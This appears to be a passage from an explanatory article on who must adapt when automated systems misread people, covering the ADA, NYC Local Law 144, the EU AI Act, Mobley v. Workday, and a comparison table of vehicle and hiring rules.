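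Two of the main examples fall largely outside the Act's high-risk rules. Cars have their own approval rules, so most of the Act doesn't apply to their braking systems. An ordinary company's telephone menu is usually not high-risk either, even if it repeatedly gets the same caller's surname wrong. Its supplier must make sure callers know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

### Does an applicant have to reveal a disability?

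In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires employers with at least 15 staff to make reasonable accommodations for the known limitations of qualified applicants, unless this would cause undue hardship. The applicant usually has to ask for the accommodation. For example, an applicant who stutters could ask for a written interview instead of one that software transcribes and scores. He doesn't need any special wording, but he has to tell the employer that he needs a change for a medical reason. If the disability isn't obvious, the employer may ask for reasonable documentation.

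The law reduces how much he has to adapt to the software, but he has to ask for an alternative. He first has to know that software will assess him and suspect that it will misread his speech. Then he has to describe a medical condition to strangers who haven't yet seen his work, and perhaps wait while they arrange something else. He may have to repeat this with every employer he applies to. It would be illegal for an employer to hold the request against him, but he would have trouble detecting it.

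Other parts of the ADA don't depend on a request. Employers may not use tests that screen out people with disabilities unless the tests are job-related and consistent with business necessity. They must also choose and administer tests so that the results reflect an applicant's skills rather than an impairment in speaking, hearing or using their hands, unless the test is meant to measure that ability. An interview score that falls because the software couldn't transcribe a stutter appears to violate this rule. But the rule is hard to enforce, because the applicant would usually have to sue to find out why the score was low.

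Employers could avoid most of this by offering every applicant a choice of formats without asking why. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, partly supports such a choice. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgment. Employers must publish a yearly audit for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the software. The notice must explain how to request another selection process or an accommodation, but the law doesn't require the employer to provide another process. The audit doesn't have to cover disability.

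Accents and dialects get less protection than disabilities. Federal law prohibits discrimination by race and national origin, including *disparate impact*, in which a neutral-looking test disadvantages one group without a good business reason. But it doesn't entitle anyone to a different interview because of an accent. An April 2025 executive order also directed federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, although individuals can still bring them.

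A different part of the ADA covers customers. It requires a bank or shop that answers calls with an automated system to make that system work with relay services, in which an operator passes on what the caller says. In one kind of relay service, the operator is trained to understand people with speech disabilities and repeats their words clearly. This helps, but the caller has to go through another person to use a system that the business chose.

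### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American lawsuit over hiring software concerns whether the software's developer can be liable as well as the employer. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, said he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read the application.

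In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let Mobley's disparate impact claims proceed. She accepted that Workday could count as the employers' agent if, as he alleged, they had delegated some of their applicant screening to it. In May 2025, she let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over can join. The group could be very large, since Workday had told the court that its tools rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue.

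Those rulings decided who could be sued and whether applicants could join together. They did not find that the software discriminates.

If Workday can be liable, the company that can change the software has a reason to look for its blind spots. An employer with a few hundred applicants might see no pattern, but Workday handles applications for thousands of employers. Applicants also don't need to have asked for anything in advance to bring such a case, which matters because nobody can request an accommodation for their age. But they can sue only after the harm is done, and they need the companies' data to show that the software treats one group worse.

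### Who has to change under each rule

| Rule | Who has to change | What it leaves to the non-user |
|---|---|---|
| US high-visibility clothing rules | Road workers and their employers | Software may not detect the clothing |
| FMVSS 127, from 2029 or, if postponed, 2031 | Carmakers | No tests with reflective clothing, wheelchairs or rain, and none with children at night |
| Euro NCAP night tests | Carmakers that want a good rating | Reflective clothing is not a required scenario |
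| Proposed marker lamps | No one, since they are optional | The lamps don't show whether the car has detected anyone |
| Comparative negligence | Anyone who was careless, including the pedestrian | Not adapting could reduce compensation |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software developers | Older products, financial loss and discrimination |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Developers and deployers | Postponed, and the person has to ask for an explanation |
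| ADA accommodation duty | Employers, usually once someone asks | Knowing about the software, revealing a disability and asking each time |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers | No right to another selection process |
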